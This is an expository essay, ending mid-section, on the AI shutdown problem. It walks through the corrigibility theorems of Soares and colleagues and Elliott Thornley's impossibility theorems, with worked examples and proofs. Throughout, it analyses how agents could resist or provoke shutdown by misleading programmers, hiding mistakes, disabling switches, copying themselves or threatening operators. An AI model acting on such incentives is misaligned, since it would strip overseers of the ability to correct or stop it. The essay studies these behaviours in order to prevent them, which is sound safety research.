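# Whether AI Agents That Accept Shutdown Can Also Be Useful: The Impossibility Theorems and Their Assumptions

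## What it means for an agent to be shutdownable and useful

The shutdown problem is how to build an artificial agent that is useful and that people can still switch off. An agent here is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, whether it moves a robot arm or browses the web. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues formalized the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015), and theorists have since proved further theorems suggesting that the two aims conflict. Roughly, if an agent is competent enough to be useful and its preferences are as orderly as decision theory usually requires, it will often try either to stop people from pressing its off-switch or to get them to press it.

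The difficulty arises because an agent that is off achieves very little. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're ...". A coffee-fetching robot has a reason to stay on if it registers that coffee arrives more often when it keeps running, even if it has no fear of death. The same holds for agents that make money or prove theorems. Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012), who developed this argument, therefore treated self-preservation as something that very different goals have in common. This pattern is usually called instrumental convergence.

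An agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without that reason being decisive. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad considers a narrower version of the problem, limited to agents whose actions would lead to catastrophe. He notes that an agent may have many goals at once, and that one of them could be respect for human preferences, which could count against self-preservation. It does not follow that the agent will resist shutdown until someone specifies its goals and how much each one weighs. This is a fair objection to the informal argument and a good reason to want theorems, which have to state their assumptions.

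Agents that always did what people wanted would also shut down whenever people wanted them to, so building such agents would solve the problem. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) doubts that anyone should count on this. No simple formula captures what people prefer, and developers make the most capable systems by deep learning, an enormous process of automated trial and error that produces systems they understand poorly. In a companion essay, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, Thornley adds that an agent may learn the wrong goal even when its training always rewards the right behaviour, and that an agent aware of being in training might pretend to have the right goal. A shutdown button is attractive because it is supposed to work even if the agent has learned the wrong goal.

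These worries don't apply to an agent that can't interfere with its shutdown. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has no information that people could turn it off and no means of stopping them. Thornley calls an agent powerful if it can interfere with people's ability to shut it down. Such an agent might disable its switch, copy itself to other servers or block access to its power supply. It might also bargain with the person at the button, or threaten them. Developers could try to deny agents these means, but much of an agent's usefulness comes from web access and the ability to communicate with people, which can also be used to interfere. Thornley therefore focuses on the agent's motives, in the sense of what it acts as if it wants.

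### Three requirements

Thornley states the problem as three requirements. The agent must

1. shut down when someone presses its shutdown button,
2. not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursue its goals competently.

An agent that meets the first two is shutdownable. One that meets the third is useful.

The first requirement is not enough on its own, because an agent could shut down whenever the button was pressed but make sure that nobody ever pressed it. The agent also must not cause a press, because an agent that wanted to be off would neglect its work. Soares and colleagues add that if such an agent could not reach the button itself, it might deliberately do harm so that its programmers would press it. Thorstad drops this half of the requirement, since he does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when it would otherwise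 bring about a catastrophe.

The first two requirements are easy to meet on their own. An agent that cares about no outcome and picks its actions at random has no reason to go after the button, but it won't do anything that anybody wants done either. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) discusses a related case, an earlier design by Martin and colleagues. Their agent receives a negative reward in every state except shutdown, where the reward is zero, so it heads for shutdown as soon as it can. This agent is fairly safe but not very useful, and strictly speaking it also fails the second requirement. Thornley refuses to settle for useless agents because, if they are the only shutdownable ones, some developer may choose to build an agent that is useful but not shutdownable.

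Soares and colleagues wanted a broader property, which they call corrigibility. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers when they try to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other agents. They chose the button as a small model of corrigibility and did not expect real agents to have literal buttons. Their formal version of the button problem has five conditions, four of which correspond to Thornley's three requirements. The remaining condition is that the agent builds subordinate or successor agents only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.

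So an agent could be shutdownable without being corrigible, for instance if it didn't repair a broken shutdown button. But an agent that resists shutdown is not corrigible. Any obstacle to making agents shutdownable is therefore also an obstacle to making them corrigible, while a solution to the shutdown problem would still leave the problems of preventing deception and getting agents to repair the button.

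### Trajectories, lotteries and preferences

Proving anything about such agents requires specifying exactly what they choose between. Thornley's framework resembles the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. At each time step, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions, or informally, one possible life of the agent. Its length is the time the agent runs before it shuts down.

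The agent usually cannot be sure which trajectory an action will lead to, so each action corresponds to a lottery, a probability distribution over trajectories. A single trajectory counts as a lottery in which that trajectory has probability 1. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs. If it wrongly believes that cutting a wire will disable the button, its lottery for cutting the wire assigns shutdown a low probability.

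Agents have preferences over lotteries. Thornley takes weak preference as the basic notion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy glosses as "at least as good as", and defines three further relations from it:

- The agent strictly prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y and does not weakly prefer Y to X.
- It is indifferent between X and Y if it weakly prefers each to the other.
- It has a preferential gap between X and Y if it weakly prefers neither to the other.

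An agent's preferences satisfy completeness if, for any two lotteries, it weakly prefers at least one to the other. Such an agent has no preferential gaps. An agent ranks two actions the same way it ranks the lotteries they give. Thornley assumes that an agent never takes an action when it strictly prefers another available one.

The best-known theory of how to rank lotteries is expected utility theory. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Decision Theory*, put its core in a sentence: under uncertainty, one should prefer the option with the greatest expected desirability. If u(t) is the number, or utility, that the agent gives to trajectory t, and p(t) is the probability of t under lottery L, then the expected utility of L is

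EU(L) = Σ p(t) · u(t).

Suppose an agent's utility is the number of facts it discovers. An even chance of five facts or none has an expected utility of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5, so the agent prefers this gamble to two facts for certain. It can have this preference without calculating expected utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if an agent's preferences over lotteries obey certain axioms, those preferences maximise the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. One of the axioms is completeness, which rules out preferential gaps. An agent that ranks everything by a number must satisfy it, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

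### The small-improvement test

Indifference and preferential gaps are hard to tell apart at first, because in both cases the agent lacks a strict preference. In the companion essay, Thornley infers preferences from behaviour: an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. To distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, one can improve one option slightly and offer the choice again.

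A person choosing between careers as an accountant and a clown might have no preference between accounting at $60,000 a year and clowning at $45,000. If she were indifferent between them, raising the accountant's salary by one dollar would make her prefer accounting, because she would rank accounting at $60,001 above accounting at $60,000, and accounting at $60,000 level with clowning. But she would very likely still have no preference, and a lack of preference that survives an improvement like this is called a preferential gap. By contrast, someone indifferent between two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills would prefer whichever one gained a fourth. A preferential gap need not survive every improvement, and the person choosing a career might well take the accounting job at ten times the salary.

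Philosophers have used this test for decades to argue that some options are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the version about preferences back to the 1950s and gives Joseph Raz's example of choosing between life as a lawyer and life as a clarinettist. Some critics reply that one career is better or the two are equal, and we just don't know which. Others say that "better" is vague and that these are borderline cases, as some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. This dispute matters less for designing agents, because a designer who adopts Thornley's behavioural reading needs to know how the agent chooses, not how the options really compare in value. If the agent still chooses sometimes one option and sometimes the other after one is slightly improved, it has a gap in the relevant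 sense.

### An agent that discovers facts

Thornley's main example is an agent trained to discover facts. Its operators may shut it down early or late, so its trajectories come in two lengths, and in either case it may discover anything from zero to five facts. There are then six short trajectories and six long ones. Within each length, the agent ranks them from worst on the left to best on the right:

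| Shutdown | Worst | | | | | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (short) | no facts | 1 fact | 2 facts | 3 facts | 4 facts | 5 facts |
| Late (long) | no facts | 1 fact | 2 facts | 3 facts | 4 facts | 5 facts |

The order within each row comes from the requirement that the agent be useful. If the agent did not prefer five facts to four when both runs end at the same moment, nobody could rely on it to find the fifth. Real agents would follow this order less strictly, and Thornley requires only that a useful agent generally prefer more facts to fewer.

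The table does not show how the agent ranks a trajectory in one row against a trajectory in the other, such as whether it would rather find three facts and stop early or find four and stop late. An early button press puts the agent in the top row, and a later press puts it in the bottom row. An agent with a preference between rows can therefore gain by influencing the button.

### What an impossibility theorem can do

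Soares and colleagues proved their results for expected-utility maximisers, and Thornley's three theorems cover a wider class of agents. Each theorem shows that any agent meeting a set of conditions will, in specified situations, behave in the unwanted way or have preferences that tend to lead to that behaviour. An agent without the unwanted behaviour or preferences must therefore violate at least one of the conditions. The theorems do not prove that no agent can be both shutdownable and useful.

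Thornley observes that we can be no more confident that an agent will leave its button alone than we are that it violates at least one of the conditions. An engineer who is 70 per cent sure of a violation can be at most 70 per cent sure that the agent will leave the button alone.

She may have to be much less sure than that, because violating a condition doesn't guarantee that an agent is shutdownable. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A violates the common condition that preferences be transitive, but it could still disable its off-switch. Thornley therefore asks of each condition whether developers could feasibly train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help to keep the agent shutdownable. When he first went through the list in 2024, he found no condition for which both answers were a clear yes.

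The proofs are about preferences and utilities, and they don't show that a useful agent must have many preferences of a certain kind. That is a separate claim about what competence requires, and Thornley introduces it with the word "plausibly". Someone could accept the proofs and still look for an agent that does good work without those preferences.

Even if rational people ought to satisfy a condition, it doesn't follow that artificial agents should. Thornley places the project in what he calls constructive decision theory, which asks how we want artificial agents to behave and how to make them behave that way. A designer can give up Completeness, or any other axiom, if the agent still does its job and doesn't interfere with the shutdown button.

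## From a preference about the button to an action on it

If an agent can get more of its task done by staying on, an apparent remedy is to reward it for shutting down after the shutdown button is pressed. Using a small mathematical model of an expected-utility maximiser, Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will sacrifice some of its task to prevent a press if the reward is too low, or to cause one if the reward is too high.

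### The three-step model

The agent first takes an action. The programmers then either press the button or don't, and the agent observes which. The agent then takes a second action, which can be to shut down. For each possible first action, the agent has a belief about how likely the programmers are to press the button.

The agent solves this problem from the end. For each opening action and each observation, it finds the final action that would give it the most utility. Then it picks the opening action with the highest expected utility, given how it will act later. If a is the opening action, o is the observation and A₂(a, o) is the final action the agent would choose after them, the agent picks the a that maximises

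Σ p(o; a) · u(a, o, A₂(a, o)).

Here p(o; a) is the probability of observing o after taking a, and the sum runs over the possible observations. If an opening action changes the chance of the button being pressed, that effect enters the sum like any other.

The programmers start with two utility functions. The task utility function is their first attempt to write down their goals. It may contain mistakes, which is why they want a button. The shutdown utility function gives the agent a reward, c, if its final action is a shutdown and a smaller number if it isn't.

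Soares and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic to assume anyone could write the shutdown function, because shutting down is hard to define for a capable agent. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, halting its heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, while dismantling everything it has built could keep parts of the agent running for days. They set this difficulty aside in their model by assuming that the programmers know which final actions count as a shutdown.

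The programmers want to combine the two functions into one that meets five desiderata:

1. After a press, the agent has an incentive to shut down.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only to the extent that they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects, it maximises the task utility function.

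The simplest combination uses the task function if the button stays unpressed and the shutdown function if someone presses it. After a press, the agent's utility depends only on whether it shuts down, so it shuts down. This combination gives the agent no incentive to build obedient successors, because an agent that has built a successor without a button still gets the shutdown utility c by shutting itself down. Even without successors, the size of c is a problem.

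On its own, the shutdown function could use almost any numbers. An agent that gets 1 for shutting down and 0 for carrying on behaves the same as one that gets 1,000 and 999. Once the programmers combine the two functions, however, the agent can compare c with what it expects to get from its task, and the size of c determines whether it does better with the button pressed or unpressed.

### Too small a reward, or too large

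Suppose the agent's default action is worth 10 if the button stays unpressed, and the agent thinks there is a 0.5 chance of a press. It could mislead the programmers to cut that chance to 0.1, or provoke them to raise it to 0.9, but either would leave it with only 9 from its task if the button stays unpressed. After a press it gets c, whatever it did first.

| Opening action | Chance of a press | Worth if unpressed | Expected utility |
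|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 10 | 5 + 0.5c |
| Preventing | 0.1 | 9 | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Causing | 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 + 0.9c |

If c is 5, the default has an expected utility of 7.5, preventing has 8.6 and causing has 5.4, so the agent misleads the programmers. If c is 12, the figures are 11, 9.3 and 11.7, so it provokes them. If c is 9, the default is highest at 9.5, against 9 for each of the others. Preventing beats the default when c is below 7.75, and causing beats it when c is above 10.25. Between these limits the agent leaves the button alone.

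Soares and colleagues prove this in general. Their Theorem 1 concerns any action that costs the agent something on its task and makes a press less likely. For every such action there is a threshold, and if c falls below the threshold, the agent prefers that action to the default. The proof works out how much the agent gains by switching:

EU(preventing) − EU(default) = δ(v − c) − qχ.

In the example, v = 9 is the value of the preventing action if the button stays unpressed, and δ = 0.4 is how much that action raises the chance of this. The button would have stayed unpressed anyway with probability q = 0.5, and in that case the agent loses χ = 1 by switching to the preventing action. Switching therefore has an expected gain of δ(v − c) and an expected loss of qχ. Lowering c increases the gain without limit and leaves the loss unchanged, so a low enough c always makes prevention worthwhile.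 The threshold is c = v − qχ/δ, which is 9 − 0.5/0.4 = 7.75.

Theorem 2 covers the opposite case. For any action that makes a button press more likely but worsens the agent's performance on its task, the agent prefers that action to the default if c is high enough.

Some actions that fit these descriptions aren't sinister. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts extra effort into making a new subagent corrigible, which may reassure the programmers and so make them less likely to press the button. Some kinds of manipulation also don't fit the descriptions, so the theorems don't define manipulation. They apply to any manipulative action that has this form, and a capable agent would probably have some such actions available.

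The range of safe rewards depends on how much utility the agent loses by manipulating the button. If it loses χ whether it prevents a press or causes one, and the probabilities stay as they are, the agent leaves the button alone when the reward c lies between 10 − 2.25χ and 10 + 0.25χ.

| Cost of manipulation | Agent prevents a press if c is below | Agent causes a press if c is above |
|---|---|---|
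| 1 | 7.75 | 10.25 |
| 0.5 | 8.875 | 10.125 |
| 0.1 | 9.775 | 10.025 |
| 0.01 | 9.9775 | 10.0025 |

The safe range narrows toward 10, the value of the default action, as manipulation reduces the task's value by less. The range is lopsided because this reduction affects the agent's payoff only if the button stays unpressed. The agent expects that to happen nine times in ten when it tries to prevent a press, but only one time in ten when it tries to cause one. If it could cause a press with certainty, the reduction would never affect its payoff, and the upper limit would be exactly 10 however large the reduction was.

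We should expect a capable agent to find ways to manipulate that require giving up little reward. It needs only one manipulative action that is worth taking, so c has to be safe against every action it can take. A reward of 9.5 would be safe if manipulation required the agent to give up 1 unit of reward, but not if the agent then found a way to do it by giving up only 0.1. Clumsy methods matter less, because an action that required giving up 1 unit and only cut the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.45 would be worth taking only if c were below −1.

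The safe range also changes with the value of the default action. If that value rose to 12 and manipulation still reduced the agent's utility by 1, the lower limit would rise to 9.75, so an agent with a fixed reward of 9 would start preventing button presses. Utility indifference is a design meant to address this by continually adjusting the reward to match what the agent would otherwise expect.

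*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a related result about an agent that maximises expected discounted reward without seeing the full state of its environment. The agent won't switch itself off if it expects more reward from continuing, which follows almost directly from what it means to maximise reward. The theorems of Soares and colleagues go a little further, because in their model the agent accepts a loss on its task in order to act before anyone has pressed the button.

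### A situation where only the button is at stake

Thornley's First Theorem reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. It concerns what he calls a shutdown-influencing state, in which the agent has three options. It can choose Leave and not interfere with the button, in which case it believes there is a probability g of a press at the next time step. If it chooses Prevent, the probability falls to f. If it chooses Cause, the probability rises to h. So

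0 ≤ f < g < h ≤ 1.

Either someone then presses the button and the agent shuts down immediately, or no one presses it and the agent keeps running. The agent's choice affects only how likely each outcome is. Given either outcome, all later events have the same probabilities whichever option the agent chose. Thornley calls an agent shutdown-averse in such a state if it would reliably choose Prevent, and shutdown-seeking if it would reliably choose Cause.

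This setting excludes cases like the reassuring subagent. Ordinarily, an agent may make a button press less likely just by doing good work, and nobody would want to train it not to. In a shutdown-influencing state, the work goes equally well whichever option the agent takes, so a preference among the options can only be about the button or the act of interfering with it.

It also means that interfering doesn't set the agent back on its task. In the earlier example, removing that setback would shrink the safe range to a single point. An expected-utility maximiser would choose Prevent with c at 9.99 and Cause with c at 10.01. The First Theorem extends this result to agents whose preferences may not fit any utility function. The assumption that interfering doesn't set the agent back is unrealistic, since interfering usually takes time and energy. Thornley drops it in his Third Theorem.

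Thornley's theorem refers to the lotteries the agent predicts after each choice, which he calls the predicted unpressed and pressed lotteries. On(Leave) can stand for the lottery the agent predicts if it chooses Leave and the button stays unpressed, and Off(Leave) for the lottery it predicts if it chooses Leave and someone presses the button. On(Prevent), Off(Prevent), On(Cause) and Off(Cause) work the same way. These are lotteries over whole trajectories, which include the agent's earlier actions, so On(Leave) and On(Prevent) differ, but only in which option the agent took in the shutdown-influencing state.

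### The six conditions

The theorem applies to agents that satisfy all of the following.

- Option Set Independence: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y when it is choosing from one set of options, it weakly prefers X to Y whatever set it is choosing from.
- Backward Induction: for each action it could take now, and each state that could come next, the agent predicts which lottery it would then choose, or would get without choosing. It uses these predictions to work out which lottery each present action gives.
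- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: if two trajectories are identical except for what the agent did in shutdown-influencing states, it is indifferent between them.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, it is also indifferent to any shift of probability from one part to the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
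- Better Chances: whenever p is greater than q, the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers pX + (1 − p)Y to qX + (1 − q)Y.

Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation only rules out a preference between trajectories that are identical except for whether the agent tried to interfere with the button. The agent can still care a great deal about whether someone presses the button.

One condition requires that an agent be indifferent to shifts of probability between outcomes it is indifferent between. Thornley illustrates this with an agent that is indifferent between X and Y. If the agent satisfies the condition, it is also indifferent between 0.1X + 0.4Y + 0.5Z and 0.3X + 0.2Y + 0.5Z, because the second mixture differs only in moving 0.2 of probability from Y to X.

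Every expected-utility maximiser satisfies Better Chances. The expected utility of pX + (1 − p)Y exceeds that of qX + (1 − q)Y by

(p − q) · (EU(X) − EU(Y)),

which is positive exactly when X has the higher expected utility. Such an agent also satisfies Transitivity and is indifferent to shifts of probability between equally good parts of a lottery. But an agent can meet all three of these conditions without maximising expected utility. In particular, Completeness is not on the list, so the theorem covers agents that have preferential gaps between some of their options.

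By the First Theorem, any agent that meets the six conditions acts on its preferences about the button in shutdown-influencing states. In such a state, it reliably chooses Prevent if it prefers one of its unpressed lotteries to the corresponding pressed one, and Cause if it prefers one of its pressed lotteries to the corresponding unpressed one.

### How the proof works

Suppose the fact-discovering agent expects to find two facts if someone presses the button now and four if nobody does, and it prefers the longer run with four facts to the shorter run with two. The chance of a press is 0.1 if the agent chooses Prevent, 0.5 if it chooses Leave and 0.9 if it chooses Cause.

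The proof first shows that the agent's preferences don't depend on the record of which option it took. Every trajectory that might follow from Prevent and a press has an equally likely twin that might follow from Leave and a press, and the two differ only in the option taken. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation implies that the agent is indifferent between the twins. Replacing each trajectory in Off(Prevent) with its twin gives Off(Leave), so Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries implies that the agent is also indifferent between those two lotteries. The same argument shows that it is indifferent among all the pressed lotteries, and among all the unpressed ones.

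The agent's preference for running on therefore carries over from one option to another. Suppose it prefers On(Prevent) to Off(Prevent). Writing ~ for indifference and ≻ for strict preference, we have

On(Leave) ~ On(Prevent) ≻ Off(Prevent) ~ Off(Leave).

By Transitivity, the agent prefers On(Leave) to Off(Leave). Transitivity is stated for weak preferences, but Thornley relies on the economist Amartya Sen's result that it also applies to chains that combine strict preferences and indifferences, like this one.

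A hybrid lottery, 0.1 Off(Leave) + 0.9 On(Leave), combines the outcomes of Leave with the probabilities of Prevent. Since the agent prefers On(Leave) to Off(Leave), Better Chances implies that it prefers the hybrid to Leave's actual lottery, 0.5 Off(Leave) + 0.5 On(Leave).

The agent can't choose the hybrid, because it can't have the probabilities of Prevent without choosing Prevent. The proof compares this unavailable lottery with an available one, so this is one place where it needs Option Set Independence, the assumption that the agent's preferences don't depend on which options are available.

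The agent is indifferent between the hybrid and the Prevent lottery, 0.1 Off(Prevent) + 0.9 On(Prevent), because they differ only in the record of which option it took. By Transitivity again, it prefers the Prevent lottery to the one it gets from Leave. The same argument, with a 0.9 chance of a press in place of 0.5, shows that it also prefers the Prevent lottery to the one it gets from Cause.

Backward Induction connects these lotteries to actions. The agent predicts what would happen after each choice, so it treats Prevent as the lottery 0.1 Off(Prevent) + 0.9 On(Prevent), and treats Leave and Cause as their corresponding lotteries. It therefore prefers Prevent to both and reliably chooses it. If it had preferred the shorter run with two facts, the same reasoning with the preferences reversed would have led it to choose Cause.

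When manipulating the button has no downside for the agent, it will choose Prevent however slightly it prefers to keep running and however little Prevent lowers the chance of a press. For example, it would choose Prevent even if this only cut that chance from 0.5 to 0.49.

### Which conditions could a useful agent violate?

For each of the six conditions, Thornley asks whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether violating it would keep the agent shutdownable.

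He thinks an agent that violated Backward Induction wouldn't think even one time step ahead, and he finds it hard to see how such an agent could be useful. The condition is modest. It doesn't require the agent to predict the future accurately, because the lotteries reflect the agent's own beliefs, or to ignore the past, because whole trajectories include what the agent has already done.

Some authors nevertheless reject backward induction as a principle for making choices over time. Thorstad cites the economist Ken Binmore, although Thorstad doesn't challenge the condition himself. An agent could also look ahead without predicting its own later choices, by settling on a complete plan at the start and carrying it out. This would violate Thornley's condition without making the agent short-sighted, so his conclusion about usefulness seems too hasty. But the violation wouldn't keep the agent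 from interfering with the button. Any plan that begins with Leave has a counterpart that begins with Prevent, continues in the same way if the button stays unpressed, and gives the agent a better chance of continuing to run. An agent that prefers to keep running and compares whole plans would therefore still choose one that begins with Prevent.

Better Chances seems to Thornley like a precondition for minimally sensible action under uncertainty. An agent that judges each lottery by the worst trajectory it could produce violates this condition. Such an agent prefers four facts to two, but it is indifferent between a 90 per cent chance of four and a 10 per cent chance of four when the only other possible result is two, because either lottery could produce two. In the example above, it would see no advantage in cutting the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1.

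It would also be a poor researcher, because it would have no preference between a method that usually works and one that usually fails if their worst results were equally bad. And it still wouldn't be shutdownable. If Prevent could reduce the chance of a press to zero, the worst possible result would improve from two facts to four, and the agent would choose Prevent.

The First Theorem needs Thornley's version of Better Chances, which says that an agent that strictly prefers X to Y also strictly prefers a higher chance of X to a lower one. Thorstad's restatement, Monotonicity, is too weak. It says only that an agent that weakly prefers X to Y also weakly prefers a higher chance of X to a lower one. The worst-case agent satisfies Monotonicity, since it is indifferent between the two chances or prefers the higher one, but it doesn't reliably choose Prevent in the example.

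Thornley is more open to the idea of useful agents that violate Transitivity or Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, but he doubts that these violations could keep an agent shutdownable. His doubt comes from the two conditions' role in the proof, which is mainly to show that the record of which option the agent took doesn't affect its preferences. An agent could in principle be intransitive there. It might prefer the hybrid lottery to Leave and be indifferent between the hybrid and Prevent, and still not prefer Prevent to Leave. But intransitive preferences could just as easily appear elsewhere, where they wouldn't keep the agent shutdownable. To place the violation so precisely, a developer would have to know how to make the agent treat Prevent differently from Leave, which is most of the original problem.

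Philosophers have challenged both kinds of principle. Thorstad mentions Larry Temkin's work against transitivity and Lara Buchak's work against Independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. He describes Thornley's condition about shifted probabilities as a weakened version of Independence. He again reports the objections without endorsing them.

Even if these critics are right about what rationality permits, the agents they defend might still interfere with their buttons. Many people who reject Independence want to allow an agent to give extra weight to its worst outcomes. In the example with two facts and four, such an agent would still choose Prevent, provided it gave some weight to every increase in the chance of the better outcome. It would still be indifferent to the record of its choice, and Prevent would still give it a better chance of four facts. Its unusual attitude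 to risk affects other choices, such as whether to accept a gamble instead of a certain but middling result.

Option Set Independence is a more promising condition to violate, because doing so could directly change how the agent treats the button. People's preferences sometimes depend on what is available, and Sen has argued against requiring them to be independent of the menu. For example, a polite guest might decline the last slice of cake but take a slice if there were two. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running rather than stop in most situations, but not when its options included a way to influence the button. Thornley thinks agents designed for utility indifference violate this condition, and he sees some promise in them, though they have problems too.

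The remaining condition is Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thornley calls it a natural contender because developers could try to train an agent to dislike interfering with its button, but he doubts they could be confident that the aversion was general or strong enough. Thorstad thinks an agent that cares about human preferences would violate the condition anyway once someone had asked it to shut down.

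An agent can also satisfy all six conditions and avoid the theorem's conclusion by having no preference between the pressed and unpressed lotteries. Better Chances works in both directions, so such an agent also has no preference among Leave, Prevent and Cause. It has no reason to prevent or cause the button press, but it also has no reason to choose Leave over the other two. The agent must lack a preference between the specific lotteries it faces, so having preferential gaps elsewhere isn't enough. How often a useful agent could lack this preference depends on how many preferences it needs to do its job.

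## Why useful agents have preferences about the button

Thornley proved two further theorems which suggest that a useful agent will often have a preference about whether anyone presses its shutdown button. The Second Theorem shows that a discriminating agent, one that distinguishes finely between better and worse results, will usually have a preference about shutdown too. The Third Theorem shows that a patient agent, one willing to give up something now for a larger gain later, will sometimes accept a sacrifice to get the button pressed or keep it unpressed.

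### The Second Theorem

The theorem applies to any agent whose preferences satisfy Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. The First Theorem requires the first two conditions but not Completeness.

If the agent lacks a preference between X and Y, the Second Theorem implies that it prefers another option to X exactly when it prefers that option to Y, and that it ranks an option below X exactly when it ranks that option below Y.

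The proof takes a few lines. Since Completeness rules out a preferential gap, the agent must be indifferent between X and Y. If it prefers some lottery X⁺ to X, then

X⁺ ≻ X ~ Y,

and by Transitivity it prefers X⁺ to Y. If it prefers X to some lottery X⁻, then Y ~ X ≻ X⁻, so it prefers Y to X⁻. Option Set Independence lets the proof join these preferences into one chain, even if the agent never chooses from a set that contains all three lotteries.

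Thornley applies this to the fact-discovering agent, whose six short and six long trajectories form 6 × 6 = 36 pairs. Suppose the agent is indifferent between finding three facts in a short run and three in a long run. It prefers a long run with four facts to a long run with three, so it must also prefer the long run with four to the short run with three. By the same reasoning, it prefers the short run with three to a long run with two. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long trajectory. This means it can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs and must have one in at least 30.

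The share of pairs in which the agent can lack a preference shrinks as the range of possible results grows. If the agent could find anywhere from zero to 100 facts, there would be 10,201 pairs, and it could lack a preference in at most 101 of them.

An agent reaches the maximum of six only if it is indifferent between short and long runs with equal numbers of facts, which means it doesn't value running time for its own sake. Of its 30 preferences, 15 favour the long run and 15 the short one. But an agent deciding whether to protect its button won't usually face the pairs in which the short run has more facts, because it keeps the facts it has already found if it continues running. If it has found two, it will still have at least two if it carries on, so it has a reason to do so as long as it sees some chance of finding a third.

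### How discriminating must a useful agent be?

The proof takes the order within each row as given. That a useful agent must have roughly this order is Thornley's judgement. A less discriminating agent could have fewer preferences about shutdown. The fact-discovering agent might, for example, treat some different numbers of facts as equally good:

| Results the agent tells apart | Most pairs without a preference | Fewest pairs with one |
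|---|---|---|
| Every number from 0 to 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 0–1, 2–3 and 4–5 | 12 | 24 |
| None, and at least one | 26 | 10 |
| No difference at all | 36 | 0 |

The agent that only wants at least one fact has a reason to keep its shutdown button from being pressed until it finds one. After that, it gains nothing from running longer. For a job with a clear end point, such as booking a particular flight, the agent may not need to distinguish between outcomes any more finely than this. It would suit research badly, because people want more than one fact. And if the agent were never quite certain that its fact was true, it would still have some reason to keep running and check.

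Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so his judgement is hard to deny for choices that the agent actually faces. If it reliably takes the route to five facts over the route to four, it prefers five. But Completeness and Transitivity cover every pair of lotteries, including many that the agent will never choose between. Good performance at finding facts is evidence about how the agent ranks runs of the same length, but it doesn't settle how the agent compares a short run with a long one. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one or be indifferent between them, which is why Thornley proposes training agents that violate it.

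Thorstad raises a different doubt about the First Theorem. His dog wants to eat the disgusting things it picks up, but it drops them when he asks. He argues that the theorem likewise describes what an agent prefers before anyone asks it to shut down, and that a request could reverse that preference.

The Second Theorem allows this because it limits how many preferences an agent can lack, not which option it prefers. After a shutdown request, an agent might rank every short trajectory above every long one, and so prefer shutting down in all 36 pairs. It might even press the button itself, but this would do little harm once people had asked it to stop.

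The problem would arise before anyone asks the agent to shut down. Suppose it expects to find five facts if nobody asks and two if somebody does, and it prefers to find five. It then has a reason to stop people from asking, perhaps by hiding its mistakes. Thorstad's own version of the shutdown problem also forbids this. A preference for obeying requests is therefore not enough, and the agent must also care about what people would ask for if they were well informed.

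### The Third Theorem

The First Theorem assumes that interfering with the button doesn't set the agent back on its task, and the Third Theorem drops this assumption. Time an agent spends on the button is time lost for discovering facts, so it has what Thornley calls resource-preserving reasons to leave the button alone. The Third Theorem suggests that these reasons will often be too weak to stop it from interfering.

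The theorem assumes that a number can represent how well the agent achieves its goals at each time step. For the fact-discovering agent, this utility can be the number of facts it finds. A sequence of utilities represents a trajectory, with "shutdown" at the end if someone presses the button. For example, in ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩, the agent finds six facts at step 1 and two at step 2, then shuts down at step 3.

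Writing trajectories this way is accurate only if the agent has no preference between two trajectories with the same sequence. Thornley ensures this with a condition called Pareto Indifference, under which the agent is indifferent between two trajectories if they have the same utility at every step and the button press comes at the same step in both.

A perfectly patient agent doesn't care when it gets its utility. It is indifferent between ⟨1, 0, 3, 4, shutdown⟩ and ⟨0, 3, 4, 1, shutdown⟩, which contain the same numbers in a different order. The theorem needs much less than this. Its condition, Patience, compares a trajectory T with two variants that differ from it at only two steps:

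| Trajectory | Utility at the earlier step | Utility at the later step |
|---|---|---|
| T⁺ | i − e | j + ke |
| T | i | j |
| T⁻ | i + e | j − le |

The agent satisfies Patience for these values if T⁺ ≻ T ≻ T⁻. Such an agent would give up e early on to gain ke later, and would turn down an extra e early on if taking it meant losing le later. Minimal Patience requires only that this hold in at least one case where e is greater than zero.

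Suppose the agent expects ten facts at each of two steps. It would give up four facts at step 1 for six more at step 2, and it would refuse four more at step 1 if they cost it six at step 2. In symbols,

⟨6, 16⟩ ≻ ⟨10, 10⟩ ≻ ⟨14, 4⟩.

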